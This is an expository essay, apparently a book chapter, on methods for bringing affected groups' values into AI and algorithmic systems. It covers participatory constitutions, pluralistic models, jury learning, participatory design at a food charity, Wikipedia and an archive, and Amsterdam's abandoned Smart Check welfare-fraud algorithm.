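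Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. The effect on Claude itself was small. In 2024 the company added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

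OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible replies to difficult prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. Participants had favoured allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale.

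OpenAI may well have been right about that risk, but the case shows that participants were advising a company that could overrule them. Anthropic's method for choosing statements, like bridging-based ranking, favoured those that people on both sides approved of, so a demand that mattered only to one group was likely to drop out. Both samples were tiny compared with the number of users. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) could find no participatory version of constitutional AI that included anyone outside the United States. They point out that Anthropic's original list tried to represent much of the world with a principle about not offending "a non-western audience", as if that audience shared one set of views.

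### Models that represent several views

Sorensen and colleagues propose that designers stop aiming for an average person and build pluralistic models, which can represent different values. They define three forms of such models. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, 30 per cent want to charge drivers a fee, and 10 per cent want no change.

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers. It would explain the ban, the fee and the case for no change. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public considers acceptable.
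- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a shopkeeper or a wheelchair user.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked 100 times, it would recommend the ban about 60 times.

These forms suit different tasks and need different tests. Someone who wants advice would learn more from an Overton answer than from one random opinion, while a researcher simulating a survey needs the right frequencies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model whose answers change with the requested perspective may not represent that perspective faithfully. A model told to answer as a shopkeeper might produce a stereotype. To test an Overton answer, designers need evidence of which views people hold and can defend. Distributional pluralism requires data on how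 a particular population answers, which seldom exist for open questions.

All three forms require someone to decide what to include. An Overton answer that includes every opinion can present a baseless claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. A distributional model might repeat a hateful view as often as people hold it. The methods have advanced since 2024, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that developers have not yet applied pluralistic alignment to broadly available models.

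### Juries and separate agreements

Sometimes designers need a single verdict, such as whether to remove a comment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets them choose whose judgement counts. Its software learns from examples labelled by people from different groups, so that it can predict how each of those people would judge a new example. The designer decides how many jury seats each group gets. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen labellers from each group, predicts their judgements and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

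Applied to the city's survey, a 12-seat jury with six claimants would produce an average of 6.6 votes for the software (6 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.4), a narrow acceptance. With nine claimants, it would produce 5.7, a rejection. The method requires the city to state which jury it chose, though it cannot determine which jury is right. A majority label hides that choice in the make-up of the sample. The jurors are also predictions about people who may never have considered the case, so a claimant could reasonably object to being outvoted by a simulation of other claimants.

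The formula that combines the jurors' views also affects which option wins. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 points to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two options tie if designers average people's scores, but the first wins if they multiply them, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A designer who cares only about the worst-off person would also choose the first option.

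*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows several agreements instead of requiring a single verdict. Each person has a set of weights for different values, a judgement of how each value bears on each option, and a limit on how far they will move from these positions. The software links people whose positions are close enough and gradually moves those positions closer together. It cuts a link if the gap between two people exceeds what either will tolerate. Each group that remains connected ends up with its own agreement.

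The software grouped 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy in 2020. With the strictest limits, it produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. Among the eight, one group's favourite option was to make the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, and another group ranked that option last, a conflict that a single average would have hidden.

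Each group's agreement fitted its members better than a single agreement for everyone did, but this is nearly always true of smaller groups of similar people. The researchers also derived participants' limits from the distances between people's positions, instead of letting participants set their own. They preferred the version with eight groups as the best balance between fit and simplicity, and that choice determined how divided the municipality appeared to be.

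### When one decision binds everyone

Every remedy so far depends on somebody choosing the groups, the seats or the limits. A plain average depends on a choice just as much, because it weights each group by its share of the sample. The remedies are better when they make the choice visible enough for others to dispute, and worse when they make a company's preferred result look like the public's choice. Designers can reduce that danger by publishing the result under several plausible rules. If the same option wins under all of them, the choice of rule matters little, and if not, people can see what the dispute is about.

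Designers should not accommodate every value that a group holds. Gabriel argues that AI may need built-in limits against oppressive practices even when most of a society supports those practices. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. His premise that people are free and equal can serve as a rough test. A claimant who wants slower decisions with fewer mistakes makes a demand that others can weigh against their own. A resident who wants the software to refuse people of a certain religion denies those people an equal place in the decision. Many cases are less clear, and people with power may be tempted to call a demand intolerable because it is inconvenient to them.

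Being affected is not enough to justify a veto either. If the city in the restaurant example needed most owners to approve its inspections, the owners of the dirtiest kitchens could help block them. Separate consent makes most sense for a group that bears a heavy burden and has little power to avoid it, which describes benefit claimants better than restaurant owners.

Personalisation gives each user a model that fits their own values. This works fairly well for a chatbot's tone or the length of its answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that it can also reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, and some researchers want to limit it. Nor can it settle a decision that binds everyone. A family in Allegheny County can't choose its own threshold for an investigation, and Súdwest-Fryslân has to make a single choice about whether to become the country's energy supplier.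 Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, but this works only if people who agree live near one another and the policy's effects stop at the boundary.

In such cases, knowing how groups differ is still useful for changing the options. A city that keeps separate acceptance figures for non-claimants (70 per cent) and claimants (40 per cent) has a reason to ask the 120 claimants who said no what they object to. If they are afraid that their payments will stop during an investigation, the city could promise to keep paying until it reaches a decision, an offer that no rule for adding up their original answers would have produced.

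## Designing with affected groups: methods, results and limits

A city begins to negotiate with claimants when it asks why they refused its software and changes its plans in response. Participatory design moves this negotiation earlier, to when designers are still building the system. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, trace the method to Scandinavian labour movements, which wanted workers to have a say in the technology they would have to use. The method's supporters want affected people to share in making decisions as well as supply information to decision-makers.

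### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as shops and canteens. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place. Dispatchers tended to choose organisations they had used recently, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software that would save work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving to accept for a fairer spread. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the shortest drives tend to take food to places that need it less.

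Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let people involved with the charity settle this trade-off. The 23 participants were the three staff who oversaw the matching, six volunteers, and people from eight recipient organisations and six donors. The work took a year:

1. The researchers picked eight factors from earlier interviews, including driving time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
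2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which should get a donation. Software then found the weights for the factors that best reproduced these choices.
3. Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the first model.
4. Fifteen participants compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten kept the trained model and five kept their own rule.
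5. For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings.
6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

Suppose a volunteer's model adds one point for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracts one for every 10 minutes of driving. A pantry 30 minutes away in an area with 50 per cent poverty scores 2 (5 − 3). One 10 minutes away in an area with 15 per cent poverty scores 0.5 (1.5 − 1), so the model ranks the more distant pantry higher.

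The two ways of building a model sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One member of staff stressed poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She kept the model trained on those comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his choices, compared with 90 per cent for the trained model. He thought a policy should follow principles, not case-by-case decisions. This resembles the difference between stated and revealed preferences, but here each person decided which should count.

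The participants also decided how much weight each group should have, on average giving the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each staff member's model therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each recipient organisation's had 3. Most participants thought the staff knew the whole operation best, and even the donors agreed that donors should count least. The researchers had chosen the Borda count themselves. Participants found it fair, but a few said they could not think of an alternative.

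Lee and colleagues think participants are unlikely to manipulate the Borda count, because nobody can predict which donations their model will rank. But a pantry in a poor area could still gain over time by exaggerating the importance of poverty.

### What changed at the charity

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

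| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas that received food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all, fell from 68 to 42. Choosing organisations at random would have lowered it to 32, so the charity did not need participation to spread its donations more evenly. Unlike random selection, the participants' models directed food to poorer areas. However, an algorithm designed by the staff alone might have done the same, and Lee and colleagues did not make that comparison. The test was also a simulation, so no volunteer had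 to agree to make the drives. The researchers were still planning a field trial when they published.

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight came to think better of the charity, some because they learned how hard the choices were. The staff learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards, because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Her reaction was reasonable given better information, so a rise in trust may be a poor measure of whether participation worked. The participants had also chosen to take part in the study, and many already supported the charity's work.

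The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people seldom know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them. One reason for caution about relying on staff is that, in the British welfare survey, people who knew benefit claimants were no better than others at guessing claimants' views.

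### Wikipedia's quality scores

The charity's participants built the algorithm themselves, but researchers can also ask people about their values and let engineers build the system. Smith, Yu and colleagues did this in *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) for ORES, a service that scored the quality of Wikipedia edits and articles. Other software used the scores to point editors towards likely vandalism. Earlier tools had undone newcomers' first edits so rudely that many well-meaning people left.

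The researchers interviewed 16 people, including editors, volunteer developers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia. From the interviews they drew five shared values:

- less work for the people who maintain Wikipedia
- human judgement as the final authority
- support for different ways of working
- encouragement for different kinds of editors
- trust in both people and algorithms

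The researchers found conflicts between values but no obvious conflict between the groups, which they had expected to emphasise different values. For example, undoing a bad edit within seconds saves work, but it can discourage an editor who meant well. One developer suggested leaving harmless, well-meant mistakes in place for an hour, or even a day.

Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, had already faced a similar choice. He decided that the model should assess an edit by its content and ignore warnings the editor had received, because he did not want the software to use "rap sheets". He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits people had to review. The model did use an editor's experience and whether they had registered, so it could still be biased against newcomers as a group.

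Smith and colleagues based recommendations on the five values. For example, Wikipedia should tell newcomers when software has undone their edit and how to appeal. Developers could also request a version of the model that protects newcomers while keeping its overall error rate below 10 per cent. This turns a vague value, such as encouraging newcomers, into a setting that people can check and dispute.

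A bot on Spanish Wikipedia showed why such settings matter. Its developer had it undo every edit that ORES rated more likely than not to be vandalism, without checking how reliable the scores were at that threshold. Three-quarters of the edits ORES flagged at that threshold were not vandalism. Although editors believed in human authority, the community had no way to turn the bot off, so it ran for weeks.

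When the researchers posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, editors there agreed with the five values. But newcomers were hard to recruit, and people who had left after a bot undid their work were unlikely to be reading the forum. Halfaker was an interviewee and a co-author, though he did not analyse the interviews or write the results. The study produced proposals for a better system but did not test them.

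### Student volunteers and reasons

A study of a much smaller system, the selection of student volunteers for CHI, found less agreement. CHI is a large conference on human-computer interaction, and in 2019 it chose 175 volunteers from 1,204 applicants. CHI 2020 filled 60 per cent of the places by weighted lottery and gave others to outstanding former volunteers, according to its *student volunteering* page. CHI 2025 still used a lottery for 60 per cent and left some of the other places to the organisers' discretion.

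For *Power Distribution and Conflicts in Designing, Using, and Maintaining Algorithmic Socio-Technical Systems*, Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 people with various roles in this community. They found that organisers interpreted and adjusted the algorithm's results, partly to make sure the volunteers could do the work. Participants valued the algorithm as a check on the organisers' power. But when the researchers asked them to help design it, they could not agree on which values should come first, or even on what counted as a value. For example, one person might call experience a value while another sees it as a practical requirement.

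The difference from Wikipedia may arise because better vandalism detection can help nearly all editors, whereas a rule that gives one student a place takes it from another. The methods also differed. Smith and colleagues themselves sorted the interviewees' comments into broad values, such as "trust" and "less work", that few editors would object to. Park and colleagues asked people to set priorities, which exposes disagreements that broad words can hide.

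Participants in the volunteer study suggested value transparency, which means explaining why someone made a decision rather than how. For example, instead of telling a rejected student only that the lottery placed her 900th, the organisers might explain that they reserve places for former volunteers because some tasks need training. She could then object that this favours students who could afford to attend before, or that a new volunteer could learn the task in an afternoon.

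When an organisation publishes its reason for a decision, people can contest that reason even if they know little about software. Publishing it does not give them the power to change the decision, and the organisation may publish a more attractive reason than its real one. The participants suggested value transparency as a possible solution, so their support does not show that it resolves conflicts. It would probably work best where people can compare the stated reason with the organisation's later choices.

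### Recommenders and the measures that judge them

Users of recommender systems rarely get to argue about priorities. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that users mostly just judge the designers' ideas, through measures such as clicks or purchases that the designers also chose.

Ekstrand and colleagues want users and creators to help design these systems and decide how to evaluate them. They would also involve other people the systems affect, including the subjects of recommended items, such as a teacher in a viral video. They acknowledge that the field has few examples of how to include such a wide range of views in a design.

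One example comes from Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters, documents that record matters such as grants of land. In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) asked 25 experts how to judge recommendations in such an archive. They held a one-hour discussion with each of five groups of five people: archivists and librarians, organisations that supply material, the people who run the platform, researchers and other users, and publishers who use the results.

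Most groups rejected popularity as a guide, though it is common on commercial sites. One participant from the publishers' group asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another pointed out that a document nobody has looked at for 150 years may raise interesting questions. But someone from the platform group thought popular charters could help new users find their way around. Participants also disagreed about whether to show all collections equally or promote the most notable documents, and about whether researchers want surprises or only what they searched for.

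The researchers proposed eight kinds of measure from these discussions. One would check whether each collection receives a fair share of recommendations. It would show, for example, if an archive that holds 10 per cent of the charters receives only 2 per cent of the recommendations. One participant warned that the archive's contents already reflect what scholars cared about in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Matching recommendations to holdings would preserve some of that bias, so someone still has to decide what a fair share is. Another measure would track whether recommended documents later appear in published research, which is closer to the archive's purpose than clicks but takes much longer to observe.

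Choosing measures gives people more influence than commenting on a finished design, because the measures determine which version is selected, as they did at Facebook. At Monasterium.net, participants supplied the concerns, but the researchers wrote the measures, which are still proposals. The researchers also chose the 25 participants from more than 70 candidates with links to the archive, so casual visitors had little say.

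### What participants may decide

Projects like these can also give an organisation credit for sharing power that it has kept. Sloane and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of each. A person whose data trains a model without consent or pay participates only through work, while a single focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide whether to build a model at all.

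Companies have long had reasons to use participatory design without seeking justice for the people who take part. *Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American firms adopted it for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s because they wanted better products at lower cost, and office workers knew things that designers did not. Customers sometimes got a better product, but the workers who helped did not need to gain anything, especially not power. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), a study of the go-betweens who run participatory projects, repeats the warning that participants can be treated as data points and receive little or nothing in return.

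In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined what participants could influence in 80 published AI projects that used participatory methods. They also interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners involved.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
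| Give input on the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the projects, and only 18 projects met the same people more than once. The zero is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues selected the projects, since a team whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have published a paper about designing it. That selection is less likely to explain the other figures. Only eight projects gave participants a say in the kinds of choices that mattered most to families in Allegheny County, such as the target and the threshold.

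Many teams also used stand-ins for the people affected. Teachers played the part of children, actors played patients, and one company asked its own employees to represent the groups they came from. Delgado and colleagues also count models trained on people's preferences, such as the food charity's, as stand-ins. These models record what people thought at a single point in time. One researcher found that participants' priorities changed so much as they compared options that modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target".

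### Is a little participation better than none?

The practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed knew about these shortcomings, and some felt guilty. They blamed deadlines, managers' targets and short research grants. One industry interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of participation, but argued that this was better than nothing. Participants also have limited time and can't vote on every delivery a charity makes, and the law may prevent some affected people, such as children, from deciding at all.

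Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none. Organisations may take people's knowledge without giving anything back, or the process may strengthen whoever already dominates a community. Superficial consultation can also prevent more serious participation, since an organisation can say it has already consulted people. Delgado and colleagues want each team to specify what participants may influence and how much authority they have, but do not conclude that participants should control every project.

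This seems right, and it also answers the argument about the two hours. A short session that improves an on-screen explanation is useful if the designers describe it that way, but misleading if they cite it as evidence that the community supports the system. Lee and colleagues add that some systems need no participation. If everyone agreed that the charity should only minimise driving, its engineers could write the software alone.

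### Conditions for a real negotiation

The cases are good evidence for involving people early. At the food charity, participants set the weights before an algorithm existed, so nobody had to undo finished work to accommodate them. Without consulting the public, officials in St Paul, Minnesota, agreed to use pupils' data to predict which children might become offenders. They dropped the plan after an outcry over possible bias against children of colour, as Smith and colleagues recount. Boston dropped software for setting school start times after similar resistance, even though its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities. Early talks would have revealed the objections sooner, though they might not have saved either plan.

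Consulting affected groups early achieves little if the options are already fixed. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use San Francisco's school assignment as their example. Families ranked schools, but a ranking could not express a wish for a better school nearby. They suggest families could also influence the order of the priority categories, such as siblings or neighbourhood. They think combining preferences works well when people have roughly equal power and resources, citing a food charity as an example, but falls short when families are unequal and the stakes are high.

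Affected groups sometimes want no algorithmic system at all. Robertson and colleagues warn that better design choices cannot make every algorithmic system fit a community's values. Many parents in the child-welfare workshops wanted practical help for families instead of a risk score, and no choice of weights would have provided that help.

The case for pay rests more on fairness than on evidence about results. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, but 8 of the 23 left after the first sessions because their schedules or jobs had changed. None of these studies compares paid participants with unpaid ones. Sloane and colleagues insist that people who improve an organisation's software are working for it. Unpaid sessions also favour those with time to spare. Higher pay might also have helped recruit the people who eat the charity's food, although the charity would first have needed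 a way to reach them.

Participants' decisions also need some binding force, but this can leave room for judgement. At the charity, participants' votes determined the twelve organisations on the dispatcher's list. Nearly all participants wanted a person to make the final choice, because a dispatcher might know, for instance, that a certain organisation makes peach pies. The screen showed how each group had ranked the options, so dispatchers would know when they were going against a group's wishes. If participants only give advice, the organisation can ignore it, and its willingness to listen becomes clear only when they oppose the system itself, as a council representing benefit claimants did in Amsterdam.

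## When the affected group says no: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud check

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed software called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. In March 2022, an official council of benefit claimants and their representatives advised the city to stop. The city changed the software and continued for another 20 months. It also gave its models and documents to three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint story, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the city's own papers document both sides of the dispute.

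### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to an investigator. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

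The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It was also anxious to avoid another scandal after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since claimants who receive too much must repay the excess. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

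Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first judgement. It used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The designers chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the software's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

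The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether city staff would find an application "investigation-worthy". The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a civic AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that such records could pass caseworkers' past biases on to the model.

### Sharing out the wrongful investigations

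The city defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigation across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the formula as the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The table compares this measure with two others for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
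|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city rejected that measure because it mainly describes how efficiently the software picks cases, and officials were concerned about harm to people investigated without cause.

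The city's choice is easy to explain to the public, but it can hide a difference in how often innocent people in each group are flagged. In these figures, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city would call it fair. But an applicant who had done nothing wrong would have a 19 per cent chance of being flagged if Dutch (10 ÷ 53) and a 25 per cent chance if not (10 ÷ 40). The difference almost disappears when very few applications need investigating, as seems to be true of ordinary applications in Amsterdam.

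### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and income. It had up to 15 members, including claimants and people from interest groups. Staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and explained the data, the characteristics and the plans to test for bias. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet told the journalists, "Everyone was against it." She was a long-standing member of the council and had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

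The Participation Council wrote in its March 2022 letter that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Goelzer (2024) lists three concerns in *Slimme Check*, an account of the project for the city's research website: some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory; the city would be processing everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities; and it was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

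The letter called the software "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would profile 1,000 applicants to find 30. The city also claimed proportionality as an advantage of Smart Check, but it was comparing the software with its caseworkers. If the software chose better than they did, fewer people would face a needless investigation. Both arguments are reasonable. The city already held the data and screened every application, so the software would not have introduced screening. But the claimants doubted that so much screening was justified, and it could be unjustified even if the software did it better.

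The designers dropped age and other variables that might discriminate, and used fewer variables overall. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They did not accept the advice to stop, and using fewer variables did not address the objection to profiling everyone. The city partly addressed the concern about democratic control in 2023 by listing Smart Check in the public register. However, members of the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

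The Participation Council took no further part in the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He may have been right, but the city could still have responded to the reasons they gave in their letter. One of their predictions, that the software might discriminate, was about to be tested.

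### Bias in one direction, then the other

In May 2022, two months after the letter, the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Specialists re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

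The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before introducing such software. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a non-Western nationality and 100 with a Western one, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are labelled investigation-worthy. The team can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the 40 as 1.25, so that both groups contain 50 investigation-worthy people. They then weight the remaining records up for the non-Western group and down for the Western group. This makes the model less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

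On the earlier applications, this removed nearly all of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The team did not try to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, so it could not have noticed this.

In the city's internal tests, the corrected model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city began a pilot with real consequences. The software screened nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

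The reversal is hard to interpret because the pilot was small. If the software wrongly flagged 100 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22 per cent difference would mean 55 women and 45 men. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. This may be why Goelzer calls the bias analysis "inconclusive" while the journalists describe the model as biased. The pilot gave good reason to doubt that the correction had worked, but weaker evidence about which groups the software would harm over several years.

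### Two accounts of the pilot's accuracy

The city and the journalists also disagree about whether Smart Check was better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. Its article *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the software was no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

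The two sides may have been counting different things. One of the pilot's goals was to lower the proportion of false positives. Suppose caseworkers send 70 of every 1,000 applications to investigators and 38 of those investigations, or 54 per cent, are unnecessary. If the software sends 100 and 50 are unnecessary, the proportion falls to 50 per cent, but 12 more people face a needless investigation. An official and a claimant could disagree about whether this is an improvement. If the city meant that the number of wrongly flagged people fell, its account contradicts the journalists' findings, because more investigations with about the same success rate must produce more needless ones.

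The comparison with caseworkers was shaky in any case. Lighthouse Reports explains that the software fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications to compare. The joint story describes a person reviewing each application at the same time, but the register describes an employee checking the software's label after it was assigned. An employee who had seen the label couldn't give an independent second opinion. Any comparison with the old method therefore had to use different applicants from an earlier period.

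The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. In the training data, a score of 0.56 meant a slightly better than even chance that a case warranted investigation. If only 7 per cent of real applications needed investigation and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of people flagged. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which is harder to explain.

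The journalists' evidence has its own weakness because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff therefore ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, and they could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### The decision to stop

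Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had informally advised the city on its AI projects. In early November 2023, he recommended ending Smart Check. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city could not rule out that the software would discriminate, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing. Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation, which took place in March 2024. On 17 April, the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

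Amsterdam's local audit office had urged the city's executive to discuss with the city council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply of 10 October, the executive promised to do so in the first half of 2024. It also argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. Six weeks later, before that discussion was due, Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain it was free of bias, a very demanding standard that the caseworkers could not have met either.

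### Compared with whom?

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city itself had found to be biased in the same direction as the pilot's software. De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody at the city had tried to correct systematically.

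De Zwart doubted that anyone could engineer fairness into the model. Reweighting by nationality might equalise the results for migrants as a whole but leave the software unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The pilot's size supports his doubt. Sorting its applications by sex, Dutch nationality, parenthood and four age bands would give 32 groups averaging 50 people each. If the software flagged one person in ten, each group would have about five flagged people, too few to distinguish bias from chance.

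Berkers pointed out that the same problem applies to caseworkers, so it is a poor reason for preferring them. De Zwart's other argument is stronger. He said the city had not shown that the software was useful enough to justify the risk of discrimination, and the pilot gave no clear evidence that Smart Check would spare people needless investigations. If Smart Check had halved the number of wrongly flagged people in every group the city could measure, insisting on certainty would have been much harder to defend.

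Claimants rejected the choice between software and caseworkers. When the journalists asked van der Vliet, she agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her group had always said so. She and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Benefits had not kept up with living costs, people had to document every change in their lives, and officials treated them with distrust. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that software would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls" and would make mistakes harder to correct. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

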